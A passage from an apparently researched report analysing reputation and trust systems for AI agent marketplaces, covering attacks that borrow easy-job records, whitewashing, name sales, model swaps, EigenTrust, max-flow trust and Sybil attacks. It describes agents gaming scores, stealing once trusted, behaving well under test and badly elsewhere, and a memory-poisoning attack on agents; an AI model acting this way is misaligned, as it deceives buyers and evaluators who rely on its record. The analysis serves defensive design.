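| Adaptive pooling | Borrows in proportion to the correlation between skills | 0.94 | The two skills really are correlated among honest agents |
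| Capped borrowing | Limits the contribution from other skills | 0.94 | A smaller contribution still makes up the whole estimate |
| Detection | Flags agents with a perfect easy record and no target jobs | 0.94 | A flag has no effect unless somebody acts on it |

The gate works because it blocks borrowing when an agent has no direct evidence on a skill, while adaptive pooling and the cap only change how much borrowed evidence counts. The gate also preserves much of the benefit of pooling. In the simulated case where pooling reduced regret from 0.176 to 0.107, every agent had done one job on each skill, so the gate would not have blocked any borrowing.

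Like the cap, a limit on the number of easy jobs an agent can put on its record fails because one job is enough. But one job is enough only when the estimator makes no allowance for short records. If the buyer added the Beta score's two imaginary jobs to each agent's record on the target skill, U's estimate would become (0.1 × B + 1) / (0.1 × B + 2), which is 0.52 after one conversion and 0.92 after 100. The attack would still work against many honest agents, but it would take dozens of easy jobs instead of one, and a limit on easy jobs or a lower β would make it harder.

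An attacker can get past the gate by attempting the target skill and failing. With one failed phone job and 64 perfect note-taking jobs, its estimate is

(0.1 × 64 × 1 + 1 × 0) / (0.1 × 64 + 1) = 6.4/7.4 = 0.865

This was enough to win the phone tasks again. With two failed jobs and the same 64 successes, the estimate was 6.4/8.4, or 0.762, and the attack failed. The best honest agent's estimate must therefore lie between 0.762 and the earlier estimate that won.

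More generally, an attacker with m failed target jobs needs m × s / (β × (1 − s)) perfect easy jobs to reach an estimate of s. Three things raise that number:

- **Stronger competitors.** Matching an honest agent with an estimate of 0.95 after one failure takes 190 easy jobs.
- **A lower β.** At 0.05, reaching 0.865 after one failure takes 128 easy jobs instead of 64.
- **A stricter gate.** If the buyer required two direct jobs before it borrowed any evidence, an attacker that failed both would also need 128.

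Xia and Wang call this trade-off steep, and it is steep compared with an attack that takes a single job, but the money involved may be trivial. At 5 cents each, 64 currency conversions would cost U's operator $3.20 if it had to buy them from itself, and real customers might pay for them instead. U could also skip the 64 easy jobs by getting one target job right, either by luck or by buying the answer from a competent agent. It would then pass the gate with an estimate of 1.0. The Beta score's imaginary jobs would reduce that advantage too, which is a reason to use them together with the gate.

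How much the gate would hurt honest agents is unknown. Every honest agent in the AppWorld data had already attempted phone tasks, so the gate never excluded one, and the detection method never flagged one by mistake. In an open market, an honest agent that has done well at one skill and wants to start on another would have exactly the same record as the attacker. The gate would stop it from using that record to win its first job on the new skill. A platform could offer it a test task, and an attacker without the skill would gain little by taking the test and failing.

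Both the test task and the gate need a reliable way to tell success from failure. Xia and Wang analyze only work that a program can check. They do not claim to stop Sybil identities, and no score that treats all agents alike can fully stop them. For summaries, translations and other work with no automatic check, the direct evidence would be a customer's rating. An accomplice could then give U one top rating for the target skill, and U would pass the gate with a perfect estimate without having done the work.

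## Does an old record still describe the agent that carries it?

A true record on the right skill can still mislead if whoever earned it no longer does the work. R's 190 good reports are attached to a name, and R's operator can break the link between a name and the conduct behind it. The operator can swap a tarnished name for a new one (whitewashing), sell the name, or keep the name and replace the agent's language model, instructions (the "prompt") or tools.

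### Free names make every newcomer suspect

A new agent starts with a Beta score of 0.5, so an operator whose agent has fallen below 0.5 gains by re-registering it under a new name. Honest newcomers then start with the same score as returning cheats. Suppose 100 good and 100 bad sellers enter a market each month, and 10 of the good ones and 60 of the bad ones fail their first job and re-register. The next month's new names belong to 110 good sellers and 160 bad ones, so the share of good sellers falls from 50% to 41%.

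Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, calculated the loss this suspicion causes. In their model, members of a large population meet in random pairs, and each either cooperates or cheats. Two cooperators get 1 each, and two cheats get 0 each. When a cheat meets a cooperator, the cheat gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1. In each period a fraction α of the players leave and new ones replace them. Everyone can see the history of every name, and anyone can take a new name for free.

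If names were permanent, players could cheat anyone who cheated in the previous period, and that threat would keep nearly everyone cooperating. If players can change names freely, the threat fails because a cheater can return as a newcomer. The players could instead agree that a single act of cheating ends cooperation for everyone, but then one dropped connection mistaken for cheating would end cooperation across the whole market.

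A more durable convention makes newcomers "pay their dues". Newcomers cooperate with established players, who cheat them some of the time. The dues must be high enough that cheating and then changing names doesn't pay. Cheating gains a player 1. Coming back as a newcomer costs it 2 if it meets an established player who collects dues (it gets −1 instead of 1), and 1 if it meets another newcomer (it gets 1 instead of the 2 it could have collected). The average cost is 2 − α, and the player is still in the market with probability 1 − α. Established players must therefore collect dues with a probability q that satisfies

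(1 − α) × q × (2 − α) = 1

If a fraction α of players leaves each period, the average payoff per period is 1 − α/(2 − α) instead of 1. At 10% turnover, q is 0.58 and the average payoff is 0.947. At 20% turnover, the average payoff is 0.889. Friedman and Resnick prove that when the population is large and players occasionally make mistakes, no other equilibrium does noticeably better.

Cooperation mostly survives free names, but honest entrants have to pay dues. Those who stay can recover some of these dues from later newcomers, though an agent set up for one short project cannot. The dues are often lower prices or worse terms. U, for example, might sell its lithium prices at a discount, or accept payment only after the buyer has checked them. Friedman and Resnick conclude that such transfers waste less than restricting newcomers to small jobs, because the other side gains from a discount,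 while nobody gains when a newcomer forgoes a large job.

An entry fee would replace the dues and let established players treat newcomers well, but a single fee rarely suits everyone. Friedman and Resnick imagine a market where 10% of players leave each period and rich players value money a hundredth as much as poor players do. To deter a rich player from cheating for a gain of 1, the fee for a new name would have to be about 111, since 0.9 × 0.01 × 111 ≈ 1. A poor player expects to stay for ten periods and earn at most 10, so it would never join.

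Their preferred solution is a name that each person can obtain only once per market. An intermediary checks the applicant's real identity, then certifies a pseudonym without seeing it, using a cryptographic method called a blind signature. This is like signing a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper, which copies the signature onto the letter inside. Other players know that the holder has no second certified name, but nobody, including the intermediary, knows who the holder is. Players then return to nearly full cooperation without a fee. A cheat could still borrow other people's identities to obtain more certificates. For AI agents, the certificate would have to go to the operator, because an operator can keep creating new agents that have never applied for one.

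### When does a good name become worth burning?

In Friedman and Resnick's model, a cheat gains the same amount each time. Gatta and colleagues model an agent that handles customers' money and can steal more as its reputation grows. The agent has a score and a "maturity", the depth of the record behind the score, both between 0 and 1. In their numerical work, customers entrust it with business worth v = √(score × maturity) each period. An honest agent earns a fee of 6% of v. A thief takes 70% of v, pays 0.05 to re-enter the market, and starts again with score and maturity both at 0.01. The agent weights the next period's income by a discount factor β.

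The solution is simplest when reputation changes very slowly. An honest agent's present and future fees are then worth 0.06v / (1 − β), and the choice depends heavily on how much the agent values the future:

- **β = 0.9:** Honesty is worth 0.6v. Theft is worth 0.7v − 0.045, after the re-entry cost and a little income under the new name. The agent steals once v exceeds about 0.45, so customers are in most danger from the agents with the best reputations.
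- **β = 0.95:** Honesty is worth 1.2v, and the agent never steals.

Whether theft is worthwhile also depends on the cost of re-entry. At β = 0.9, theft would be worthwhile at every level of reputation if re-entry were free, but a cost of 0.11 would always deter it. A deposit of 8% of the business would also always deter theft if locking up money costs 3% a period. Someone who compared only the current period's gains from theft and honesty would demand a deposit of about 61%.

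These thresholds assume that a thief's new name stays near the bottom indefinitely. When Gatta and colleagues solved the full model numerically, the formula was accurate if reputation moved about 0.1% of the way from old evidence to new each period, and became less accurate as that rate rose to 20%. They also found theft was generally worthwhile in fewer situations when the thief had to start again than when it could keep its old name and damaged record. U, whose Beta score was still 0.981 after it stole $500, would have no reason to whitewash unless the score weighted jobs by value.

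Deposits also affect the quality of honest work. Gatta and colleagues prove that an agent that never steals puts in the same or less effort as its required deposit rises, because the deposit makes extra business less profitable. Effort also tends to rise with maturity and to fall as the score rises, because the agent has less left to gain.

In a real market, β is hard to observe. An operator that plans to close next month has a very low β, whatever its agent's record.

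### Buying somebody else's good name

An operator that is about to close can also sell its name. *What's in a Name?* (Tadelis, 1999) models firms whose only asset is a name and customers who cannot see when a name changes hands. In this model, some sellers always buy names, and there is no equilibrium in which only good sellers buy good names.

The reasoning is clearest in *The Market for Reputations as an Incentive Mechanism* (Tadelis, 2001), which uses a later model to study effort. If nobody traded names, every name with a successful record would belong to the seller who earned it. Customers would pay those sellers more, so newcomers would want to buy their names. If only good sellers bought them, a good name would be proof of quality and command a high premium. Bad sellers would then be willing to pay more for one than good sellers would, because they have worse prospects of building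 a record themselves.

Suppose half of all sellers are good and succeed 90% of the time, while the rest always fail. Each seller works for two periods and then retires. If names can't be sold, one success proves that the seller is good. If retiring sellers can secretly sell their names, and good and bad newcomers buy them in equal numbers, half the successful names have new owners and half of those owners are bad. A successful name then belongs to a good seller only 75% of the time. In Tadelis's formulas, the premium for a successful name over a new one falls from 58% to 41% of the value of a successful job.

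Customers in this model know that some names have been sold, and they lower their offers to account for it. They overpay bad sellers who bought names and underpay good sellers who kept theirs, but their offers are right on average. A buyer that relies on a Beta score does not adjust for name sales, so hidden sales would mislead it systematically.

A seller close to retirement normally has little reason to keep working hard, but a market for names may give it one, because it can sell its name. In Tadelis's later model, this makes old sellers' incentives as strong as young sellers'. Filipovich (2000) studied several other model economies and found that trade in names did not improve outcomes and could worsen them, so the benefit depends on the details of the market.

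### A new model under the old name

Suppose R's operator switches to a cheaper language model that gets only 60% of reports right. R's Beta score would fall below 0.9 only after 31 jobs, about 12 of them bad. The model might also change without the operator knowing, since companies that host language models sometimes update them without notice.

Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026), in *Dissociative Identity*, argue that problems like this make reputation unsuitable for language model agents altogether. They compare an agent's score to a credit score for a person with dissociative identity disorder, where one name covers several personalities that may act differently. Their argument has four steps:

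1. Reputation works only under eight conditions, which human beings roughly meet because each has one lasting body.
2. Language model agents fail these conditions by construction. Operators can swap their parts, a prompt can change their character, their memory is detachable, and copies cost almost nothing.
3. A score therefore gives false assurance, and attackers can exploit it.
4. Punishing the operator instead works only while an identifiable operator is in control, and such operators are becoming rarer.

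They conclude that designers should replace reputation with constraints and real-time monitoring. The table shows their objections to relying on a software agent's reputation alongside the position of an operator whom buyers can identify.

| Condition | Why the software agent fails it, according to Hu and colleagues | Does an identified operator meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting identity | Any component can change under the same name | Yes, unless someone buys the company |
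| Continuity of behaviour | Prompts, updates and long conversations alter it | Partly, through its choice of models and checks |
| Repeated dealings | A different agent may answer next time | Yes, while it stays in business |
| Memory | Its model does not learn from punishment, and others can edit its stored notes | Yes |
| Observable conduct | It can behave well under test and badly elsewhere | Partly, since it can also hide its conduct |
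| Sensitivity to sanctions | A bad score does not hurt it | Yes, through lost income |
| Costly identity | Copies are nearly free | Only if registration is costly or strict |
| Learning from others' punishment | Agents share no common experience | Yes |

The first step is too strong. A record can help a buyer predict what an agent will do, or it can deter the agent from behaving badly, and only deterrence requires an agent that minds losing business. A buyer can learn from a thermometer's past errors although the thermometer has nothing to lose. Hu and colleagues reject using a record for prediction too, and call reputation "meaningless" for agents whose behaviour keeps shifting. Yet they call only trust in an agent's commitments impossible, and say that changes to the agent leave predictions from its past regularities "degraded". How far those predictions degrade depends on how much the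 agent changes. Hu and colleagues also cite Friedman and Resnick as proof that cooperation collapses when participants can freely change names, but Friedman and Resnick proved that most cooperation can survive, with newcomers bearing the loss.

For the second step, Hu and colleagues collect good evidence that agents can change a great deal. In work they cite, giving a model a persona made its output up to six times as toxic, and an attack using only ordinary queries planted false memories in agents with 98.2% success. But this doesn't show how often the agents people hire change, or by how much. That would require success rates for the same agents before and after typical updates, which Hu and colleagues do not report. If nobody changes R's model, prompt or tools, its record may predict its work quite well.

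Easy copying is a more limited threat than the third step implies. Hu and colleagues describe "fork laundering", in which an attacker queries a trusted agent many times to imitate it, then runs a modified copy under another name. The copy gains the original's abilities but not its record, so it would fool only buyers who judge agents by how closely they resemble the original.

Whether reputation can still work for operators depends on the fourth step. Hu and colleagues accept that today's hosted services have operators who can bear the consequences. They also explain the reputations of corporations by the people behind them, who can lose money or jobs, and this explanation applies equally to the company that runs R. Their argument shows that reputation can't deter the software itself and that it predicts behavior less well whenever an agent changes without anyone noticing, but it leaves the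 reputation of an identifiable operator largely intact.

Long chains of delegation are harder to handle because R's operator may not understand what U did. The operator still chose to let R hire U, though, and buyers can keep a record of such choices. If an agent has no owner and pays for its own computing, there is nobody to punish, and its score can only be used to predict its behavior. Hu and colleagues point to agents on blockchains that control their own wallets, but they don't estimate how common these are.

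### Tying the record to the right thing

The proposed repairs address different breaks:

| Repair | Dropping a name | Selling a name | Replacing the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bind the record to an accountable operator | The bad record follows the operator | Works unless someone buys the whole company | The operator bears the loss, but the score still lags |
| Make identities non-transferable | No effect if new names are free | Blocks open sales | No effect |
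| Make transfers visible | No effect | Lets buyers reconsider the record | No effect |
| Reset or discount the record after a change | No effect | Helps if a sale counts as a change | Addresses it directly, if someone discloses or detects the change |

Binding the record to an operator is the only one of the four that deals with whitewashing, and it also gives the operator a reason to test a new model before using it. The operator can keep its identity private by using a once-only certificate. The binding fails if operators can set up shell companies cheaply, and strict identity checks would exclude some honest entrants. Each agent would also still need its own record. Otherwise an operator could build a reputation with one good agent and use it to get work for a bad one, much as an attacker uses easy jobs to win hard ones.

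Making an identity non-transferable, for example by tying it to a blockchain token that can't be sold, doesn't stop its owner from handing over the passwords or replacing everything behind the token. It also means that a retiring owner can't sell the name and so has less reason to protect it. Visible transfers keep that incentive. *Selling Reputation When Going out of Business* (Hakenes and Peitz, 2004) shows that a reputation can keep its value even when customers see the owner change, because in equilibrium they expect the new owner to be good too. *Observability and Sorting in a Market for Names* (Deb, 2012) finds equilibria in which competent firms set themselves apart through the names they buy. Tadelis, by contrast, finds that visible sales can reduce the total benefit to buyers and sellers. Identities in the ERC-8004 registries are transferable tokens, so a sale of the token is public,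 but a sale of the company that holds it may not be.

To handle a change of model, Hu and colleagues propose "configuration binding", a cryptographic link between an agent's name and its exact model, prompt, tools and memory. Any change would trigger a new evaluation and reset the agent's reputation. They acknowledge that it is unclear how fine-grained the link should be. If a change in memory counts, an agent that saves notes after each job would never accumulate a record.

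A full reset also discards useful evidence and gives operators a reason to avoid or hide upgrades. Discounting the old record is a compromise. The table shows R's Beta score if its operator changes the model and R then completes 20 jobs.

| Old record | Score at the change | After 20 jobs, if 60% are good | After 20 jobs, if 95% are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept in full | 0.946 | 0.914 | 0.946 |
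| Reduced to a tenth | 0.909 | 0.762 | 0.929 |
| Discarded | 0.500 | 0.591 | 0.909 |

Keeping a tenth of the record exposes the worse model much faster than keeping all of it, and does little harm to an equally good model. The right fraction depends on how similarly successive versions perform, which a registry could estimate from past upgrades.

An operator that hides the change avoids the discount. Jøsang and Ismail's forgetting factor still offers some protection because it doesn't depend on disclosure. With λ at 0.9 and a long record of 95% good work, R would start at 0.875 and fall to about 0.72 after seven jobs with the 60% model. However, forgetting also caps the scores of agents that never change.

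## How does trust pass through a network of agents?

A buyer's own experience covers very few of the agents it could hire. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports 157 days of x402 payments, in which 162,882 buyers made 66 million payments to 50,390 sellers. Even if every payment was between a different buyer and seller, only 0.8% of the 8.2 billion possible pairs dealt with each other. In a 90-day sample, 51.1% of the pairs that did deal had only one payment between them. In subjective logic, one good job leaves an uncertainty of 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1, so even those buyers know little about their sellers.

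A buyer can use other agents' experience where its own is lacking, but it then has to decide whose reports to rely on. Most systems treat trust as transitive: if the buyer trusts agent R, and R trusts agent U, the buyer has some reason to trust U. Systems differ in how much trust is lost in passing through R.

### Sharing out trust across the whole network

The oldest widely used method is PageRank, which Brin and Page published in 1998 to rank web pages. In the form that Seliuchenko gives, the scores r satisfy

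r = α Mᵀ r + (1 − α) v

M gives the share of each page's links that go to each other page, and v gives every page equal weight. A hypothetical reader follows a random link with probability α, often set at 0.85, and otherwise jumps to a random page. A page's score is the share of time the reader spends on it. A link from an important page counts for more because the reader visits that page more often.

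Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (2003), adapted this to file-sharing networks, where users download files from strangers and some of the files are fakes. Each agent i starts with a local score for every agent j it has dealt with, s(i,j), the number of good dealings minus the number of bad ones. It then turns these into shares:

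c(i,j) = max(s(i,j), 0) / Σ max(s(i,k), 0), summing over every agent k

Suppose a buyer has had nine good jobs and one bad one from R, two good jobs from S, and one good and four bad from T. Its local scores, good jobs minus bad ones, are 8, 2 and −3, so it gives 80% of its trust to R, 20% to S and none to T. Normalising the scores this way stops an agent from outvoting everybody else by giving a friend a score of a million.

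Normalisation also discards information. T, which let the buyer down, gets the same zero as U, which the buyer has never hired. An agent that has hired only one supplier gives it 100% of its trust, even if that supplier was mediocre. And because the local score subtracts bad jobs from good ones rather than measuring the rate of good jobs, an agent with 100 good jobs and 50 bad ones gets a larger share than one with 20 good jobs and no bad ones.

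To learn about strangers, the buyer asks the agents it trusts for their shares and weights each answer by its trust in the agent that gave it. It can then ask those agents' contacts, and so on. If this continues long enough, every agent ends up with the same list of scores. The full calculation repeats

t(new) = (1 − a) Cᵀ t(old) + a p

until the scores stop changing. C is the table of shares, and p divides trust among a few pre-trusted agents, such as the network's founders. The restart weight a is the fraction of trust that returns to them in each round. An agent with no positive local scores adopts p as its own shares.

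Take four agents and a restart weight of 0.15. A is pre-trusted and splits its trust equally between B and C. B, C and D each put all their trust in A, and nobody trusts D. The final scores satisfy

- A = 0.85 × (B + C + D) + 0.15
- B = C = 0.85 × 0.5 × A = 0.425 × A
- D = 0

Substituting the last two lines into the first gives A = 0.7225 × A + 0.15, so A = 0.15/0.2775 = 0.541. B and C each get 0.230.

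| Round | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.150 | 0.425 | 0.425 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.873 | 0.064 | 0.064 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.258 | 0.371 | 0.371 | 0 |
| Final | 0.541 | 0.230 | 0.230 | 0 |

The scores swing because trust keeps moving from A to its two partners and back. The restart keeps them from swinging forever, and they settle to three decimals after about 40 rounds. Real networks have more varied links and settle faster. A simulated network of 1,000 peers took fewer than ten rounds.

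D may be an excellent new agent, so its score of zero is not evidence of bad work. Its praise of A has no effect, because an agent that has received no trust has none to pass on.

Kamvar and colleagues simulated networks in which up to 70% of peers uploaded only fake files, each acting alone. When peers chose download sources with probability proportional to their EigenTrust scores, about 10% of downloads were fake, mostly because of honest peers' mistakes. The method assumes that peers who provide good files also report honestly on others. A malicious "spy" can exploit this assumption by uploading good files and vouching for bad peers.

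### Limiting how much trust can cross

Flow methods give each link a capacity instead of a share. Suppose the capacity is the dollars one agent has paid another without complaint, and V is an accomplice of U:

- The buyer has paid R $10 and S $6.
- R has paid U $4.
- S has paid V $3.
- V has paid U $1,000.

The maximum flow is the most trust that can travel from the buyer to U if no link carries more than its capacity. An algorithm finds it by picking a path with spare capacity, sending as much trust as every link on it can still carry, and repeating. In more complex graphs, it may also have to reroute trust it sent earlier. Here the path through R carries 4 and the path through S and V carries 3, so the maximum flow is 7.

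A cut is a set of links whose removal leaves no path from the buyer to U. This graph has six cuts with no superfluous links:

| Links in the cut | Total capacity |
|---|---|
| Buyer to R, buyer to S | 16 |
| Buyer to R, S to V | 13 |
| Buyer to R, V to U | 1,010 |
| R to U, buyer to S | 10 |
| R to U, S to V | 7 |
| R to U, V to U | 1,004 |

All the trust that reaches U has to cross every one of these cuts, so the flow can't exceed the capacity of the smallest. The maximum flow always equals that capacity, because when the algorithm can find no further path, every link leading out of the part of the graph it can still reach must be full, and those links form a cut.

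Even if V paid U a million dollars, the flow would still be 7. Adding more accounts behind V would not increase it either. Only R, S or another agent that the buyer's trust already reaches can increase the flow, by paying more to U's side. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) gives a similar example in which two links of capacity 10 lead into an attacker's region. Those two links cap the flow at 20, even if the links inside the region have capacities of 1,000.

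AgentValve uses the flow to decide whether to approve a payment. It approves one only if enough capacity is free, and it reserves that capacity until the buyer gives feedback. Positive or neutral feedback releases the capacity, and negative feedback destroys it. In the example above, the buyer could never have more than $7 at risk with U and V together, however they divided the sales between them.

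The limit applies to honest sellers too, so the buyer could not buy a $50 dataset from U even if U were honest. Flow also ranks sellers coarsely. When the narrowest cut consists of the buyer's own links, all well-connected sellers get the same score, and Ramji and colleagues found such ties for 78.0% of buyers.

### Passing opinions along a chain

Jøsang, Marsh and Pope, in *Exploring Different Types of Trust Propagation* (2006), extend subjective logic's rule for discounting one rater's report to chains of recommenders. Let the buyer's opinion of R as a recommender be (b₁, d₁, u₁), for belief, disbelief and uncertainty, and R's opinion of U be (b₂, d₂, u₂). The buyer's derived opinion of U is then

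- belief: b₁ × b₂
- disbelief: b₁ × d₂
- uncertainty: d₁ + u₁ + b₁ × u₂

For a longer chain, the buyer applies the rule again at each link. The table assumes that every opinion in the chain is (0.7, 0.1, 0.2), which corresponds to seven good experiences and one bad.

| Recommenders between buyer and U | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.700 | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.80 |
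| 1 | 0.490 | 0.070 | 0.440 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.343 | 0.049 | 0.608 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.240 | 0.034 | 0.726 | 0.60 |

A long chain leaves the buyer ignorant about U, but not suspicious of it, because distrust of a recommender only adds uncertainty.

The buyer could instead assume that a dishonest R says the opposite of what it believes, so R's criticism of U would count in U's favour. Jøsang and colleagues doubt that this makes sense beyond two links. The buyer could also give an unknown recommender the benefit of the doubt if most recommenders in the market are honest. But if 99% are honest, one confident recommendation from a stranger would produce a belief of 0.99, so Jøsang and colleagues suggest using this rule only for the last link. *Subjective Logic Operators in Trust Assessment* (2013) derives another family of rules from a list of desirable properties. The right rule depends on how recommenders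 behave, which the mathematics cannot determine.

When two independent chains lead to U, the buyer can combine their evidence. It converts each opinion (b, d, u) back into r = 2b/u good jobs and s = 2d/u bad jobs, then adds the counts. An opinion of (0.49, 0.07, 0.44) corresponds to 2.23 good jobs and 0.32 bad ones. Two such opinions total 4.45 good jobs and 0.64 bad ones, which gives a combined opinion of (0.63, 0.09, 0.28).

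This goes wrong if the chains share a source. Suppose only K has ever hired U, with seven good jobs and one bad. R and S both heard about U from K, and both tell the buyer. If every link is again (0.7, 0.1, 0.2), each chain gives the buyer evidence equal to 1.13 good jobs and 0.16 bad ones. With two such chains, the buyer counts K's experience twice. With seven, the buyer would have evidence equal to nine jobs and be more certain about U than K is, although the only actual evidence is K's eight jobs.

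The buyer can avoid double counting by first using what R and S know about K to decide how far to trust K, which gives (0.63, 0.09, 0.28), and then discounting K's opinion of U once. The result is (0.44, 0.06, 0.50), compared with (0.49, 0.07, 0.44) from double counting. However many agents relay K's opinion, the buyer's belief in U can never exceed K's 0.7. But the buyer can use this method only if R and S disclose that their information came from K.

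Errors grow faster when agents also repeat one another's opinions. Jøsang and colleagues illustrate this effect, which they call "mass hysteria", with an agent that has an opinion of (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) and recommends it to six others, who recommend it among themselves. The last of them should hold (0.49, 0.07, 0.44). If it treats everything it hears as independent, it ends up with (0.76, 0.11, 0.13), a stronger opinion than the original.

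### One score for everyone, or one for each buyer

EigenTrust calculates a single set of trust scores for all buyers, and a buyer with no history can use it immediately. But every buyer then depends on the same few pre-trusted agents, and Kamvar and colleagues warn that these must not include any member of a malicious group.

Flow and opinion chains start from the buyer, so two buyers can reach different conclusions about U. This suits markets in which buyers want different things or trust different people. A buyer that has never hired anyone has no links for trust to follow, so it would have to start from somebody else's list of approved agents.

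A buyer can also personalize EigenTrust by restarting the calculation at itself instead of at the founders. If two agents, E and F, join the four-agent example and trust only each other, both score 0 when the calculation restarts at A. When it restarts at E, E scores 0.541, F scores 0.459, and the other four score 0. A simpler option is to average the global score with the buyer's own shares. If B has a global score of 0.230 but the buyer gives it a share of 0 because B cheated it, an equal average gives B 0.115.

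### What the shape of the graph changes

**Closed clusters.** E and F score nothing as long as nobody else trusts them. Now suppose B moves half of its trust from A to E. With the restart at A, the scores become

| A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.327 | 0.139 | 0.139 | 0 | 0.213 | 0.181 |

E now outranks C, which A trusts directly, and E and F together hold 39% of all trust. Trust that enters their cluster circulates between them and leaves only through the restart. In general, a closed cluster ends up with (1 − a)/a times the trust that outsiders give it, where a is the restart weight. That is 5.7 times at a restart weight of 0.15 and 1 times at 0.5. A higher restart weight contains clusters better, but it also shifts trust towards the pre-trusted agents and their close contacts. Maximum flow doesn't amplify trust in this way, because circulation inside a cluster can't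 increase the capacity of the links into it.

Systems differ in how much trust is lost as a path gets longer. In EigenTrust, trust loses 15% at every step and divides wherever an agent trusts several others. In subjective logic, it turns into uncertainty. A $7 flow is still $7 after ten intermediaries, although the buyer may know nothing about the agents at the far end. AgentValve limits the number of links in a path, mainly to prevent sabotage. A malicious buyer could send a payment along a chain of honest agents and then complain, which destroys capacity on every link. With at most H links per path, each dollar of capacity the attacker uses up can destroy at most H − 1 dollars of capacity between honest agents.

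A reputation ranking can create the hubs it then relies on. Kamvar and colleagues simulated 20 honest peers that always downloaded from the available peer with the highest score. One peer gradually took over almost every download it could serve. It was a different peer in each run, so early luck determined which one became the hub. When peers instead chose with probability proportional to score, with a 10% chance of trying a peer with a score of zero, the busiest peer supplied only 8% of downloads, and the network kept out fake files just as well.

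**An agent's score can depend on a few links.** In the original four-agent example, B and C get their scores entirely from A. If A stopped trusting B, B's score would fall from 0.230 to 0 and C's would double to 0.459, though neither had changed its behavior. In the payment graph, U would lose more than half of its flow if R withdrew its trust. The lithium buyer can reach U only through R, so what it learned about U from any of the three methods would be only as reliable as R's word.

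### Rankings for AI agents

Two proposals from 2025 apply PageRank's idea to agents, each using different evidence. Links between web pages are public but calls between agents are private, so *Internet 3.0* (Krishanamachari and Rajesh, 2025) proposes that every agent regularly report how often it called each other agent, how many calls succeeded, and the quality, delay, cost and risk of the results. An operator would audit a random 1–5% of these reports.

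Their algorithm, AgentRank-UC, builds two graphs from the reports. The usage graph records how often agents call each other, and the competence graph also takes account of how well the calls went. The algorithm runs a PageRank-style calculation on each and combines an agent's usage score x with its competence score y as

xᵖ × y¹⁻ᵖ

where p sets the weight of usage. The product penalises lopsided agents. With p at 0.5, an agent with scores of 0.09 and 0.01 gets 0.03, while one with 0.05 on both gets 0.05, though their averages are the same.

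Krishanamachari and Rajesh tested this on 100 simulated agents, including a clique of mediocre ones that kept calling each other. The table gives the range over three types of task.

| Ranking method | Clique's share of total score | Average ability of the top ten honest agents |
|---|---|---|
| Usage only | 0.14–0.17 | 0.77–0.83 |
| AgentRank-UC | 0.11–0.12 | 0.81–0.85 |
| Competence only | 0.08–0.09 | 0.82–0.86 |
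| Plain success rate | 0.06–0.07 | 0.87–0.88 |

AgentRank-UC beat usage alone, but adding usage to competence let in more of the clique than competence alone did. The plain success rate, which ignores the graph, did best. This is expected because every report in the simulation was true. The clique inflated its number of calls but never claimed false successes. Weighting reports by who made them can only help when some reporters are lying or mistaken, which this experiment doesn't test. The competence graph also shares a weakness of EigenTrust's normalisation, because a caller that uses only one agent gives that agent a full share of competence, however badly it performs.

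Shi and Joo (2025), in *Sybil-Resistant Service Discovery for Agent Economies*, use x402 payments, which are already public, and treat each payment as an endorsement by the payer. Ordinary PageRank works poorly on payment graphs because it favours infrastructure that everybody has to pay through, such as exchanges and the issuers of digital dollars. Their algorithm, TraceRank, begins with a seed score s for each wallet, drawn from outside evidence such as its trading record or social media standing. Wallets without such evidence get 0. A wallet's or service's final score is

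r(i) = s(i) + α × Σ w(j,i) × r(j)

The sum runs over everyone who paid i. The weight w(j,i) is j's share of all payments to i, after the algorithm takes the logarithm of one plus each payment's dollar value and discounts older payments.

Shi and Joo illustrate this with a spam service that collects $1 from each of 10,000 new wallets and a background-check service that collects a total of $5,000 from 50 experienced traders. The spam service receives more payments and more revenue, but TraceRank gives it a score of 0 because none of its customers has a seed score. If the traders each have a score of 0.8 and α is 0.85, the background-check service scores 0.68.

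However, the weights for each service add up to 1, so TraceRank computes an average over payers that doesn't depend on how many there are. A service that has received one cent from a single trader also scores 0.68. The amount cancels out, as the number of easy jobs did when U had no direct evidence on a skill. Averaging also lets a rival lower a competitor's score by paying it from new wallets. If the 50 traders paid $100 each and all payments are equally recent, about $232 in one-cent payments would halve the background-check service's score. Adding a fixed amount to each service's total before computing the shares, like the Beta score's imaginary jobs, would keep a single one-cent payment from earning a high score, but it wouldn't stop rivals from lowering scores. Shi and Joo report no tests of TraceRank, so it is also unknown whether wallets with good trading records choose better services.

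## What can false identities achieve, and what makes them costly?

The 10,000 new wallets that pay the spam service in Shi and Joo's example could all belong to the service's owner. Creating a wallet is free, and the owner gets the payments back. Presenting many identities as independent when one party controls them is called a Sybil attack. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) examines networks that rely on redundancy, for instance by asking several computers the same question and comparing the answers. That protection fails if one party runs most of the computers, and a score that adds up many customers' ratings can fail in the same way.

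Douceur showed that without a central authority to certify identities, a Sybil attack is always possible except under unrealistic assumptions about the participants' resources and coordination. Suppose a market admits an identity only if it solves a puzzle that keeps a computer busy for a minute. An operator with 100 computers can pass as 100 agents, and so can an operator with one computer if the market tests identities one after another. The puzzle gives an accurate count of agents only if everyone has about the same computing power and takes the test at the same time.

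### Copying the whole market

In a market that can't keep false identities out, agents can use them to manipulate a large class of reputation scores, as Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved in *Sybilproof Reputation Mechanisms*. A reputation function is symmetric if an agent's score depends only on its position in the trust graph, so that relabelling the agents moves the scores along with the labels. PageRank in its original form is symmetric. A function is Sybil-proof if no agent can create identities that match or overtake an agent that previously ranked above it. In Loiseau's (2016) statement of the theorem in *Network Economics*, no symmetric function is Sybil-proof, except useless functions that never rank one agent above another.

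The argument works by duplication. In the four-agent market of the previous section, A trusts B and C, while B, C and D all trust A, and nobody trusts D. Suppose a symmetric function ranks A above D.

1. D's operator creates four identities, A′, B′, C′ and D′, and copies the links among A, B, C and D.
2. The graph now has two identical halves. Exchanging every agent with its copy leaves the graph unchanged.
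3. A symmetric function must therefore give A′ the same score as A.
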